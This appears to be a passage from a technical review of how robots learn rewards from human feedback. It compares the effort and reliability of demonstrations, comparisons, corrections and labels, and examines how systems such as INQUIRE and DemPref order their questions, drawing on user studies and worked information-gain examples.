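*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, 2021) makes the broadest comparison, dividing the ways of teaching a machine into four groups: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. Showing means giving demonstrations, and categorising means labelling behaviour as good or bad. In a user study with two task domains, evaluating was the most mentally demanding and the least usable in both. Showing and categorising were the least demanding and the most usable.

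Fitzgerald and colleagues say that INQUIRE's four feedback types correspond to these four groups. Comparisons fit sorting well enough, which leaves corrections to match evaluating. That match is looser, because Koppol describes evaluating as identifying good behaviour, and a correction also requires the person to produce it.

The result supports assigning a low effort value to binary labels, but it does not support assigning demonstrations the highest value of the four feedback types, at four times that of a label. In the four-path example, the label scores higher on the plain ratio only if a demonstration takes more than about 2.5 times as much effort. If the two take about the same effort, as the mental load ratings suggest, the demonstration scores much higher.

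Mental load is only one kind of effort. Demonstrations on a real robot can also be physically awkward. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot arm in two ways. One used five demonstrations, given by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. Many participants struggled with the steering, and one wrote "I had a hard time controlling the robot".

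By INQUIRE's costs, five demonstrations total 100 and the mixed session totals 170, so the mixed session should have felt much harder. But people rated the two about equally easy to use, with no significant difference (p = 0.30). They significantly preferred the mixed session for future use and thought it produced the better robot. The comparisons may have seemed harder than necessary for two reasons. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one, which adds up to 11 minutes of waiting per person, and several people complained about it. The system also chose the comparisons by volume removal, which tends to produce questions that are hard to answer. With 15 people, the lack of a significant difference in ease is weak evidence that the effort was equal, but it doesn't support INQUIRE's total of 170 for the mixed session.

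### Time and convenience can disagree

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, timed how long people took to answer two types of query. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. In one session they compared pairs of trajectories, and in the other they watched one trajectory at a time and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Each session had 20 queries. Half the people started with comparisons and half with remarks.

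The typed remarks took 11.3 per cent less time per query than the comparisons, even though people had to write them. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons, which required people to watch several trajectories and choose between ones that were sometimes almost equal. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time efficiency of typed remarks, and only one with that of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for typed remarks.

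A designer who measured effort in seconds would therefore rank the comparison as more demanding than the typed remark, while one who measured it by convenience would rank it as less demanding. INQUIRE's four feedback types don't include typed remarks. The closest is a correction, because the person responds to a single trajectory and says how to improve it. Watching time should still matter for the four types. A comparison requires the person to watch two trajectories and a binary label only one, which gives some support to INQUIRE's assumption that a comparison takes twice as much effort as a binary label, at least when the trajectories are long and the answer is quick.

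The form of the answer matters as well as the type of feedback. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, recruited 36 people online to compare pairs of imaginary mushrooms, each with six features such as colour and smell. One group of 12 only picked the better mushroom, a second also said which mushroom was better on individual features, and a third also described in their own words which features had mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries and then rated the task on seven-point scales.

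The second group took significantly longer than the first and found the task more frustrating. The third group did not differ significantly from the first in time or frustration, and their answers produced a more accurate reward model from fewer examples. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. Still, it suggests that a designer can sometimes get more information from a comparison, with little extra effort from the people answering, by letting them say what mattered instead of asking them about every feature in turn.

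People also tend to ask about features when they play the learner. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes label queries, demonstration queries and feature queries, which ask about a feature directly. In the coffee example, a feature query might be "Do you mind the cup passing over the laptop?" Cakmak and Thomaz, who wrote the paper, had volunteers act as a robot learning a simple task from a human instructor. About 82 per cent of the volunteers' questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. When people rated how smart the questions seemed, 72 per cent called the feature queries the smartest, Georgia Tech reported. These figures can help a designer who wants a robot to seem sensible, but they don't measure how much work the questions take to answer, so they can't be used to set c(q).

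### Turning ratings into costs

Even good effort ratings can't be used directly in every rule, because the starting point of a rating scale is arbitrary and ratios of ratings therefore mean very little. Suppose people rate the effort of a label at 2 and of a demonstration at 4, on a scale from 1 to 7. Under the plain ratio, the demonstration would count as twice the effort. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the ratings would be 1 and 3, and the demonstration would count as three times the effort.

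Subtraction works better with ratings, because lowering every rating by 1 raises every score by λ and leaves the order of the queries unchanged. It does move the stopping point, so a designer who wants the robot to stop by itself still has to decide how many bits a rating of 4, for example, is worth. Seconds have a true zero and work with either rule, but they leave out mental strain and inconvenience, which Hirota and colleagues' results show can be greater for the quicker type of feedback. A designer could also collect both times and ratings and check whether swapping one for the other changes the type the robot chooses. If it doesn't, the exact effort values matter little.

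The measurements so far agree with INQUIRE that binary labels take little effort, but they don't clearly support its order for the other three types. The effort of giving a demonstration seems to depend on how the person gives it. Effort also varies within a type. People in Bıyık and colleagues' earlier study rated some comparisons as much easier than others, whereas INQUIRE gives every comparison an effort value of 10.

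### The cost of changing the question

Switching between types of feedback may itself take effort. The person has to put down the joystick and pick up a keyboard, or remember to give a verdict instead of a choice. The effort INQUIRE assigns to a query depends only on the query's type, so it ignores the effort of switching. This matters most when INQUIRE weighs effort, because it then mixes the types more.

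The studies above were not designed to measure this. In Hirota and colleagues' study, each person gave 20 answers of one type and then 20 of the other. Peng and colleagues gave each person only one form of question. The mixed session on the Fetch arm changed type only once, from the demonstration to the comparisons.

A designer could add a switching cost to the first query of a new type, but the rules that look only at the next question would handle it badly. Suppose the person in the four-path example has been answering comparisons, and switching to yes/no questions adds 6 units once. Staying with comparisons takes two questions, or 20 units. Switching takes 6 units plus an average of 11.25, or 17.25, which is less overall. But the plain ratio counts the whole switching cost against the first yes/no question, which then yields 0.07 bits per unit, compared with 0.10 for a comparison. The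 robot therefore stays with comparisons, and it makes the same choice at the next question.

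## When people answer some kinds of question less reliably

Someone steering a robot arm from a keyboard often produces a clumsy path that they would reject if the robot showed it beside a better one. Using the keyboard takes effort and also makes the demonstration a less reliable guide to what they want. The choice model represents this difference in reliability with a lower rationality coefficient β for demonstrations than for comparisons. Most systems ignore it. INQUIRE sets β to 20 for all four feedback types, and many others omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

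In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, and tested how much a system gains from using the measured values. Before asking, the system uses β to predict how likely each answer is, and from that estimates which type of feedback would be most informative. After the person answers, β determines how much the system updates its belief about the reward. A wrong β can therefore make the system request the wrong type of feedback and then misinterpret it.

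### Noise costs demonstrations more than comparisons

Suppose there are two equally likely rewards, A and B, and ten options. Option a earns 1 under reward A and −1 under reward B, and option b earns the reverse. The other eight earn 0 under both. A comparison shows the person only a and b, while a demonstration lets them choose any of the ten.

If a demonstrator picks one of the eight, the system learns nothing, because that choice is equally likely under both rewards. If they pick a or b, the system learns exactly what the comparison would have told it, because the odds between a and b don't depend on the other options. The information in a demonstration is therefore the information in the comparison times the chance of picking a telling option, which is

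(e^β + e^−β) / (e^β + e^−β + 8)

| β | Chance that a demonstrator picks a or b | Gain from a comparison | Gain from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.16 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 28% | 0.47 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 3 | 72% | 0.98 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 5 | 95% | 1.00 bits | 0.95 bits |

As β falls from 3 to 0.5, the comparison loses 84 per cent of its value and the demonstration loses 95 per cent. In both cases, the person confuses a with b more often. In the demonstration, a noisier person also chooses one of the eight uninformative options more often, because they outnumber the others.

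A demonstration is never the best choice here, because there is only one bit to learn and a comparison can supply nearly all of it. Ghosal and colleagues built a toy environment with more to learn. It has N directions, which could stand for features such as speed or height, and the person cares about only one of them, which they either like or dislike. Each direction has two extreme options and 2K milder ones. In the direction the person cares about, an extreme option earns R₁ if it matches their taste and −R₁ if it is the opposite, while a mild option earns R₂ or −R₂. Every option in the other directions earns a small reward, R₃.

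With one direction, comparing the two extremes beats a demonstration at every β, as in the first example. With more directions, the system doesn't know which one to ask about, so a comparison of two extremes has a 1 in N chance of being about the right one, while a demonstrator picks the direction themselves. The next table compares the two types of feedback for four directions and K = 4, which gives 8 possible rewards and 40 options, with R₁ = 1, R₂ = 0.5 and R₃ = 0.1. The comparison used is the best pair of extreme options, whether from one direction or two.

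| β | Gain from the best comparison | Gain from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.12 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 2 | 0.24 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 0.36 bits | 0.69 bits |
| 5 | 0.47 bits | 1.90 bits |

If the person never errs, a demonstration identifies the reward exactly and gives 3 bits of information, while a comparison can give at most 1. Comparisons give more information than demonstrations once β falls to just under 2 with these numbers, or to about 1 in the paper's own plot, which uses other settings.

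Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in a less artificial setting, a 10 by 10 grid in which each of four tile colours has its own reward. Their simulated people had the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, and comparisons gave the most when it was low. So a system that correctly assumes people are equally reliable across types still has to know how reliable they are. This also casts doubt on the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons.

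### Choosing the wrong type and misreading the answer

To find out which of β's two effects matters more, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. They ran four versions of the learner, which used either the true values or a default of 1 to choose questions, and either the true values or the default to update the belief.

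In this test, the β values used to choose the type of feedback mattered more than those used to interpret the answers. The default values don't reflect that this person's demonstrations are almost random and their comparisons almost perfect. With the true values, the learner switches to comparisons. If it then interprets them with a β of 1 instead of 10, it learns a little less from each one but still moves in the right direction.

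The eight-reward example shows how much information a wrong choice of feedback can lose. Suppose the person has a β of 0.5 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, and the system assumes 2 for both. It calculates that a demonstration will give 0.28 bits and a comparison 0.24, so it asks for the demonstration. The demonstration actually gives only 0.02 bits, when the best comparison would have given 0.47.

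The effect of using the default reliability values depended on how reliably the person gave each type of feedback. In a second test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations whether it used the true values or the default, so the default did little harm to its choices. But the default led it to treat those demonstrations as ten times more reliable than they were, which made the learned reward worse. In a third test, the default was again too high for every type, but comparisons were the most reliable. The learner then needed the true values to choose well, and misreading the answers also did more harm than in the first test.

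### Why it is worse to overestimate β

Ghosal and colleagues varied the reliability of simulated people while the learner kept assuming a β of 1. The learner did much worse than one with the true β when people were noisier than assumed, but about as well when they were more reliable.

Three propositions in the paper explain the asymmetry. Under the third, which is the most important, if a person makes a mistake that loses reward d, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most exp(−β · d), where β is the value the system assumes. The evidence against the true reward therefore grows exponentially as the assumed β rises. Under the second, the system also grows more confident as the assumed β rises, because each answer comes closer to ruling rewards out altogether.

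According to the first proposition, if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes. This is too strong, because the proof omits the denominator of the choice formula. In the coffee example, the person's first three answers were all correct for a laptop weight of −2, yet a weight of −4 fit them slightly better. However, a correct answer is always at least as probable under the true reward as under random guessing, so a low β slows learning but does not make correct answers strong evidence against the true reward.

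Comparing options a and b shows how large the difference is. The system starts from an even belief, and the table gives the average change, after one answer, in the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it assigns to the true reward. A positive number means the belief has moved towards the truth.

| Person's β | β the system assumes | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1.33 |
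| 3 | 3 | +0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.54 |

A system that underestimates β learns a little over half of what it could have. If it overestimates β, the average answer is harmful. A person with a β of 0.5 picks the wrong option 27 per cent of the time, and after a mistake, a system that assumes a β of 3 cuts the probability it assigns to the true reward from 50 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

The false confidence also affects later questions. Five comparisons from this person will point to the wrong reward about 12 per cent of the time. If three of the five answers were wrong, a system that assumes 0.5 still gives the true reward a 27 per cent chance and calculates an expected gain of 0.13 bits from another comparison. A system that assumes 3 gives the true reward a 0.25 per cent chance and calculates an expected gain of 0.02 bits. Under a rule that stops when the gain no longer justifies the person's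 effort, the second system is likely to end the session still favouring the wrong reward.

Later work supports this, at least for demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a different learning algorithm in grid worlds with four levels of β, from random to optimal behaviour. When demonstrations were few, the algorithm learned best when it assumed a β below the true one.

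Baur and colleagues ran a harsher test on a learner that combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They simulated comparisons with a β of 0.01 while the learner assumed 5, and separately simulated demonstrations with a β of 0.1 while it assumed 10. In two small grid worlds, the learner kept about 90 per cent of its performance when it overestimated the reliability of comparisons. When it overestimated the reliability of demonstrations, it kept 38 per cent in one grid and 50 per cent in the other, despite receiving only one demonstration and 64 comparisons. The test didn't include a learner that used the correct β for the demonstration, so some of this drop may come from the poor demonstration itself. But the result fits the idea that overestimating the reliability of a demonstration, which counts as a choice over many alternatives, does great damage.

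Underestimating how reliably people answer has drawbacks. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it still led to good behaviour, but it left the estimated reward values further from the true ones. It can also distort the choice among feedback types, which depends on their relative reliability estimates. A system that underestimates reliability for every type will favour comparisons, and one that underestimates it for a single type may never request that type.

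### Fitting β from practice tasks

To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a known reward function and ask for answers that fit it. β is then the only unknown, so the system picks the value that makes the person's answers most probable. In simulation, they used four randomly chosen practice rewards with five answers each. The average error in β was about 0.05 for all three feedback types, and the learner then did nearly as well as one given the true value.

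Seven people aged 21 to 58 then tried it on the coloured grid. They saw the points for each colour, plus a bonus of 250 for reaching the goal, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations awkward by having the marker move six steps per second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed another key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

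For each reward function, the researchers fitted β on the answers to the other four, then compared the result with a default β of 1. The fitted β produced a significantly better learned reward when the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the difference was clearest when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant with comparisons alone (p = 0.34). People answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the default underestimated β, which did little harm.

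These results match the theory, but seven people is a very small sample, and each person's five trials are not independent. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons. Because the interface guaranteed a gap in reliability, the study shows that measuring β helps when the gap is large, but not how large the gap usually is. With a comfortable interface, people might demonstrate as reliably as they compare.

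### What the practice tasks leave out

Practice tasks work only if people can act on an assigned reward. This is easy on a grid with points and a running score. It is harder for someone to move a coffee cup as if they minded the laptop twice as much as they do. People may also be more or less careful about their own wishes than about assigned ones. The study can't settle this, because the rewards in its test rounds were assigned too. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this method for its simplicity and leave open how to estimate β in practice.

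Practice also takes time. In both the simulations and the study, the system fitted β for each type from 20 answers and then learned the reward from five. This practice makes sense if the same person will teach the system many tasks and their β stays the same. For a single task, the person would give four times as many answers for practice as for teaching, and the system could instead have used the practice answers to learn the reward directly, with a cautious guess at β.

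The approach also assumes that a single number, β, can describe a person's mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with three simulated biases. Short-sighted people discounted future rewards too heavily, people with an "extremal" bias paid too much attention to the high points of a trajectory, and optimists or pessimists misjudged the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two. When a simulated person had both of those biases, the learner's loss of reward, on a scale where random behaviour loses 1, was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

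Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on practice tasks did not carry over to new ones. No combination of reward and β came close to matching the behaviour of extreme optimists. When people were very short-sighted, several rewards explained their behaviour well, and about equally well, so the system couldn't tell which was right. A good fit on practice tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the right reward.

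A bias can also affect one type of feedback but not another. Someone who misjudges how likely a robot is to slip will plan poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished trajectories accurately. If a system could detect such a bias, it could switch to comparisons, which would help more than lowering β.

Finally, Ghosal and colleagues choose questions by information gain alone and leave the time and mental strain of answering to future work. A demonstration in the study lasted 25 steps at six steps per second, or about four seconds, whereas people could take as long as they liked over a comparison. A system that maximised information gained per second might have requested several quick, poor demonstrations instead of one slow, accurate comparison.

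### Estimating reliability from ordinary answers

A system could skip practice tasks and estimate β and the reward together from the answers it receives anyway, but it couldn't separate the two because the choice model depends only on β times the reward. In the coffee example, someone with weights of −1 and −2 and a β of 5 gives each answer with the same probability as someone with weights of −5 and −10 and a β of 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless one with a lot at stake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a system can't identify β without a calibration reward.

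The ambiguity in β is less of an obstacle to choosing among feedback types than it seems. If a designer fixes the scale of the reward, for instance by requiring the weights to have length 1, β is no longer ambiguous. Even without a fixed scale, the ratio of β between two types is meaningful. If a person's comparisons fit weights of −5 and −10 and their demonstrations fit −1 and −2, both with β set to 1, their comparisons are five times as reliable as their demonstrations. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) applies this idea to groups of people. It recovers the ratios of reliability between several trainers from their choices, without calibration data, assuming that the trainers share the same preferences. A system could treat one person's demonstrations and comparisons as if they came from two trainers, since both reflect the same reward.

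The recent methods don't go that far. Two estimate reward and reliability together, but only from comparisons. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, jointly fit a person's utility function and the size of their random errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with the context. It also shows that the joint fit is not generally a convex problem, so a standard search may settle on a suboptimal solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates how skilled each demonstrator is, but uses only demonstrations. Baur and colleagues' learner does combine several types of feedback. They point out that it could infer the reliability of each type, but they set those values by hand in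 their experiments.

Even a method that did all this would need β to choose its first question, before it had any answers to estimate β from. It could start with a cautious guess of β for each type of question and ask a few questions of every type before trusting its estimates.

β may also vary within one type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own β when training language models on people's choices between two responses. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression, led to each choice, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. In tests with simulated choices, three quarters of which favoured the biased response, the resulting models preferred biased responses less often than models trained in the usual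 way. The method needs some labelled data, including 20 examples of each bias to correct the second model's estimates. As it stands, it can't help choose the next question, because it estimates bias only after the person has picked a response.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a separate β for each feature when learning from demonstrations, because demonstrators attend to some features more closely than others. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations. It then interprets the first set with a low β for that feature and a high β for the others, and the new set with a high β for that feature and a low β for the others.

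In a test of this, twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand. Demonstrations that followed an explanation improved the learned reward when the robot used these separate values, but made it worse when the robot treated all demonstrations alike. After people heard which feature the robot was unsure about, their attention shifted to it and they became less consistent on the others. The reliability of a demonstration therefore depends partly on how the robot asks for it, so a β measured with one form of request may be wrong for another.

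## How the best kind of question changes as learning proceeds

A system can't learn more from an answer than it has left to learn. In the four-path example, the demonstration loses its advantage after one comparison, because only 1 bit remains and a well-chosen query of any type can supply it. The best type then depends on the person's effort, and with INQUIRE's effort values it is the binary label under every scoring rule.

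The best kind of question changes more gradually when there is more to learn. Suppose the room has 16 parallel paths and the person never makes mistakes. The table shows the gain from the best query of each type when 16, 8, 4 or 2 neighbouring paths could still be the person's favourite.

| Paths still possible | Demonstration | Comparison | Binary label ("Is this exactly the one?") |
|---|---|---|---|
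| 16 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A demonstration is the best request at first because it has many possible answers, which helps only while the robot has many possibilities to tell apart. If the robot divides each gain by INQUIRE's effort values, the demonstration scores highest when 16 or 8 paths are left, and the label scores highest when 4 or 2 are left.

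### Why comparisons can overtake demonstrations

Demonstrations can become less informative than other types of feedback even when effort is ignored, because quite different rewards often share the same best trajectory. So when the system in the coffee example is unsure whether the laptop weight is −2 or −4, a second demonstration has an expected gain of only about 0.03 bits, versus 0.61 bits for comparing the direct path with the wide detour.

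The usual argument for requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later is that the robot initially has too little information to design a targeted comparison, while a demonstration gives evidence about many features at once. Later, the robot can design comparisons around what it is still uncertain about.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner would follow this order without being told to. Their learner had to find the weights a person put on three colour values in a 25 by 25 grid. It could ask questions in four grids, and they measured its behaviour in four others. At each of 10 turns, it found the best demonstration and the best comparison to request, then chose whichever it expected to leave the smaller set of possible rewards. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

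The learner asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. A version restricted to demonstrations learned quickly and then stopped improving, while one restricted to comparisons eventually learned more but took longer. The learner that used both behaved better in the new grids than the demonstration-only learner, and it reached that performance in fewer queries than the comparison-only learner.

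The simulated people in this test made no mistakes, and the learner scored comparisons more harshly than demonstrations. Both conditions favour demonstrations. A rule that treated the two types alike might have switched to comparisons sooner.

### DemPref: demonstrations, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues built this order into an algorithm called DemPref. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot turns them into a starting belief:

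b(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β_D · w · Σ Φ(ξ)), summed over every demonstration ξ

P(w) is the belief before any feedback, and β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The researchers set β_D to 0.02 in most experiments, while their comparison model has an implicit β of 1. The robot then asks for comparisons one at a time, updating the belief after each answer, until no comparison is worth its cost.

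The formula leaves out the denominator of the choice model, which compares the demonstration with everything else the person could have shown. The robot then doesn't have to list the alternatives, but it can lose information. In the coffee example, the path around the laptop spends no time above it, so the path earns the same reward under every laptop weight. DemPref would therefore learn nothing about the laptop from a demonstration of that path. The full choice model would cut the probability of a zero laptop weight from 33 to 6 per cent, because a person who didn't mind the laptop would probably have shown the direct path.

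### What the ordering theorem proves

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse order. They split the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers to comparisons add to that. The first part is the same in either order, because the demonstrations don't depend on what the robot has asked. The second part is at least as large when the demonstrations come first, because a robot that has seen them can still ask the questions it would have asked without them, and it may find better ones.

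In the four-path example, suppose the person's joystick is so clumsy that a demonstration reveals only whether their favourite path is on the left or the right side of the room. If the demonstration comes first, it gives 1 bit, and the robot can then gain another bit by comparing the two remaining paths. If the comparison comes first, the best pairs to compare are paths 2 and 3 or paths 1 and 4, and comparing either pair also reveals which side the favourite is on. The demonstration then adds nothing, so the robot ends with 1 bit instead of 2.

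In this example, the demonstration and the comparison would each give the robot 1 bit of information at the start. The order matters only because the robot can adapt the comparison to the demonstration but can't do the reverse. The theorem therefore supports collecting data the robot can't steer before asking questions it can adapt. It doesn't show that a demonstration is more informative than a comparison, because both orders in the proof contain the same number of each, and the result would hold even if the demonstrations were useless.

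The proof also has a gap when the robot asks several questions. It assumes that a series of comparisons chosen greedily after the demonstrations is at least as good as any series chosen without them. Greedy selection guarantees this for one question but not for several, because choosing the best next question each time can produce a worse series overall. The theorem does hold for a robot that plans the best whole series.

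The result also provides little evidence about a robot that chooses among types at every turn. Jeon and colleagues' learner could pick the start and goal of each demonstration, so it could adapt demonstrations as well as comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order of several adaptable types may depend on how informative each one is and how much time or effort it takes.

Mehta and Losey (2022) apply the theorem more broadly in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, citing it as the reason for their default order of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. But a correction responds to the robot's proposed trajectory, which depends on what the robot has already learned. Early and late corrections therefore differ, and the theorem doesn't determine where corrections belong in the order.

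In Mehta and Losey's simulation, fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee in two tasks, with six pieces of feedback for each version of the learner. Six corrections led to better behaviour than six demonstrations, which Mehta and Losey attribute to the robot updating its reward after each correction but receiving all the demonstrations before updating. Giving two pieces of feedback of each of the three types led to better behaviour than using only one or two types.

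Their study with real people suggests a reason to leave corrections until later. Two of the comparison methods let people correct part of the robot's motion instead of demonstrating the task again. But after two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from the intended task that people kept demonstrating the whole trajectory. A correction saves effort only if most of the trajectory is already right.

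### What one demonstration is worth

Bıyık and colleagues tested how much demonstrations help in DemPref, using simulations of driving, a lunar lander and a Fetch robot arm. Simulated people gave zero, one or three demonstrations and then answered comparisons. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

| Task | Comparisons needed after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without one |
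|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 20 |

In these tests, one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. The researchers chose the comparisons by volume removal, and a better method might make the saving smaller. They also ran each set-up only eight times.

Demonstrations beyond the first helped less reliably. Three were clearly better than one in the lunar lander task. In the driving task, the extra demonstrations helped only during the first 10 comparisons, and with the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce with the arm, so the extra ones concentrated the learner's belief around the wrong weights. They found that one demonstration was a reliable choice in all three tasks, which would put the switch to comparisons very early.

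A separate simulation tested whether the order of feedback matters. In each of four tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task, the robot received one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by information gain. In one version, the demonstration came first. In the other, the robot chose its comparisons without seeing the demonstration, and the researchers added it to the robot's belief afterwards.

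In these tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but the differences were small, especially with the robot arm. Leaving it out was much worse, particularly when the robot had asked few comparison questions. The researchers used only one demonstration because the two orders performed almost identically with more.

In the 15-person study with a real Fetch arm, people thought the mixed session produced the better robot. In several cases, training only on demonstrations had taught the robot to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and when the researchers tested it with the obstacle closer, it didn't reach for the goal.

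This fits the idea that comparisons repair what demonstrations leave unclear. It doesn't test the order, because nobody gave comparisons before the demonstration.

### What INQUIRE chose over 20 questions

DemPref fixes in advance when to switch question types, whereas INQUIRE compares all four types at every turn. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with 20 queries per session and a simulated teacher that never made mistakes.

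| Problem | What the system learns | What INQUIRE asked for, ignoring effort |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Eight weights for steering a simple simulated robot | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| Lunar lander | Four weights for landing safely | One demonstration, then mostly comparisons, with an occasional demonstration |
| Pizza | Four weights for where to put the next topping | One demonstration, then comparisons |
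| Parameter estimation | Eight hidden numbers, guessed directly | 14 to 18 corrections, then comparisons |

The parameter estimation problem excluded demonstrations, because a demonstration would have given the system the answer. Corrections took the early role instead, since the teacher could change a guess into any better one. Comparisons again took over once the estimate was good. The exact point of the switch is a weak guide for other systems, because INQUIRE's published formula scales corrections and comparisons slightly differently.

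This pattern changed when INQUIRE took effort into account. In the linear control problem, it asked for the extra binary labels at the start, where it had otherwise asked for a demonstration. The order of demonstration first and comparisons later therefore comes partly from treating all answers as equally easy to give.

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared INQUIRE with five other learners. Four used a single type of feedback throughout, and the fifth, DemPref, used three demonstrations followed by comparisons. After each query, the researchers measured the angle between the learned and true weights and the reward the robot earned from 10 test positions. They repeated every session 10 times.

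INQUIRE had the best average result on both measures. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting point. In that setting, DemPref's second and third demonstrations add no information because they repeat the first. When the starting point changes with each query, later demonstrations can still be informative.

Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that choosing the type of feedback at each turn works better than a fixed order, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. DemPref, the fixed-order method, chose its comparisons by volume removal while INQUIRE used information gain, so some of INQUIRE's advantage may come from choosing better comparisons. And in three of the four problems, INQUIRE followed nearly the same order every time. One demonstration followed by comparisons chosen by information gain might have done about as well, but the researchers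 didn't test this.

### When the order changes

The usual order can change with the person and the task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations from the start when people err often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Sumers and colleagues suggesting that telling a learner what to do is more efficient over short horizons, while describing what is valuable is more efficient over longer ones. The survey also cites evidence that people prefer to re-rank a robot's options when there are many possible actions, and to improve its trajectory slightly when the task is complex.

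Callaghan found that the order also depends on the form of reward function that the system assumes. He gave the same learner three forms and let it choose among the four feedback types by information gain:

- **Weights only.** Each feature has a weight, so more of a feature is always better or always worse. This is the form used in INQUIRE and DemPref.
- **Weights and targets.** The person also has an ideal value for each feature, such as covering 60 per cent of a pizza with toppings, and the reward falls as the pizza departs from it.
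- **Grid.** The reward depends on how close each feature is to a low, a middle and a high value, and the learner finds a weight for each of the three.

The simulated teacher also used one of these forms, and Callaghan tried every pairing of learner and teacher. Each session had 20 queries. On a pizza task, the weights-only learner requested mostly demonstrations, with some corrections when the teacher had targets. The grid learner also requested mostly demonstrations and sometimes corrections. Only the learner with weights and targets typically began with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons, as DemPref does.

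A likely reason is that a demonstrated pizza shows all of the person's targets at once but gives little information about which matter most. Comparing two pizzas that miss different targets can show which target matters more. In a lunar lander task, however, all the learners requested demonstrations almost exclusively.

Switching to comparisons didn't improve the result. The table shows the average final score (1 is best) on the pizza task with six features, when the learner and teacher used the same form.

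| Form of reward | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | Corrections only | Binary labels only | Learner chooses the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.432 | 0.186 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.999 | 0.695 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.999 |
| Weights and targets | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.720 | 0.591 | 0.926 |

Letting the learner choose did worse than asking only for demonstrations in six of the nine pairings, equally well in two and better in one. Each average comes from only 10 sessions, and in some pairings the scores varied widely between sessions. The test also favoured demonstrations, because it ignored the teacher's effort and scored the learner by how closely its pizza matched the teacher's ideal one, which a demonstration shows directly. Still, the results suggest that the query with the highest expected information gain about the reward isn't always the one that most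 improves behaviour.

Callaghan then ran a study in which 11 people each taught a weights-only learner and a learner with weights and targets. Each session had 10 queries. On the pizza task, both learners made much the same choices as in simulation, and both learned well.

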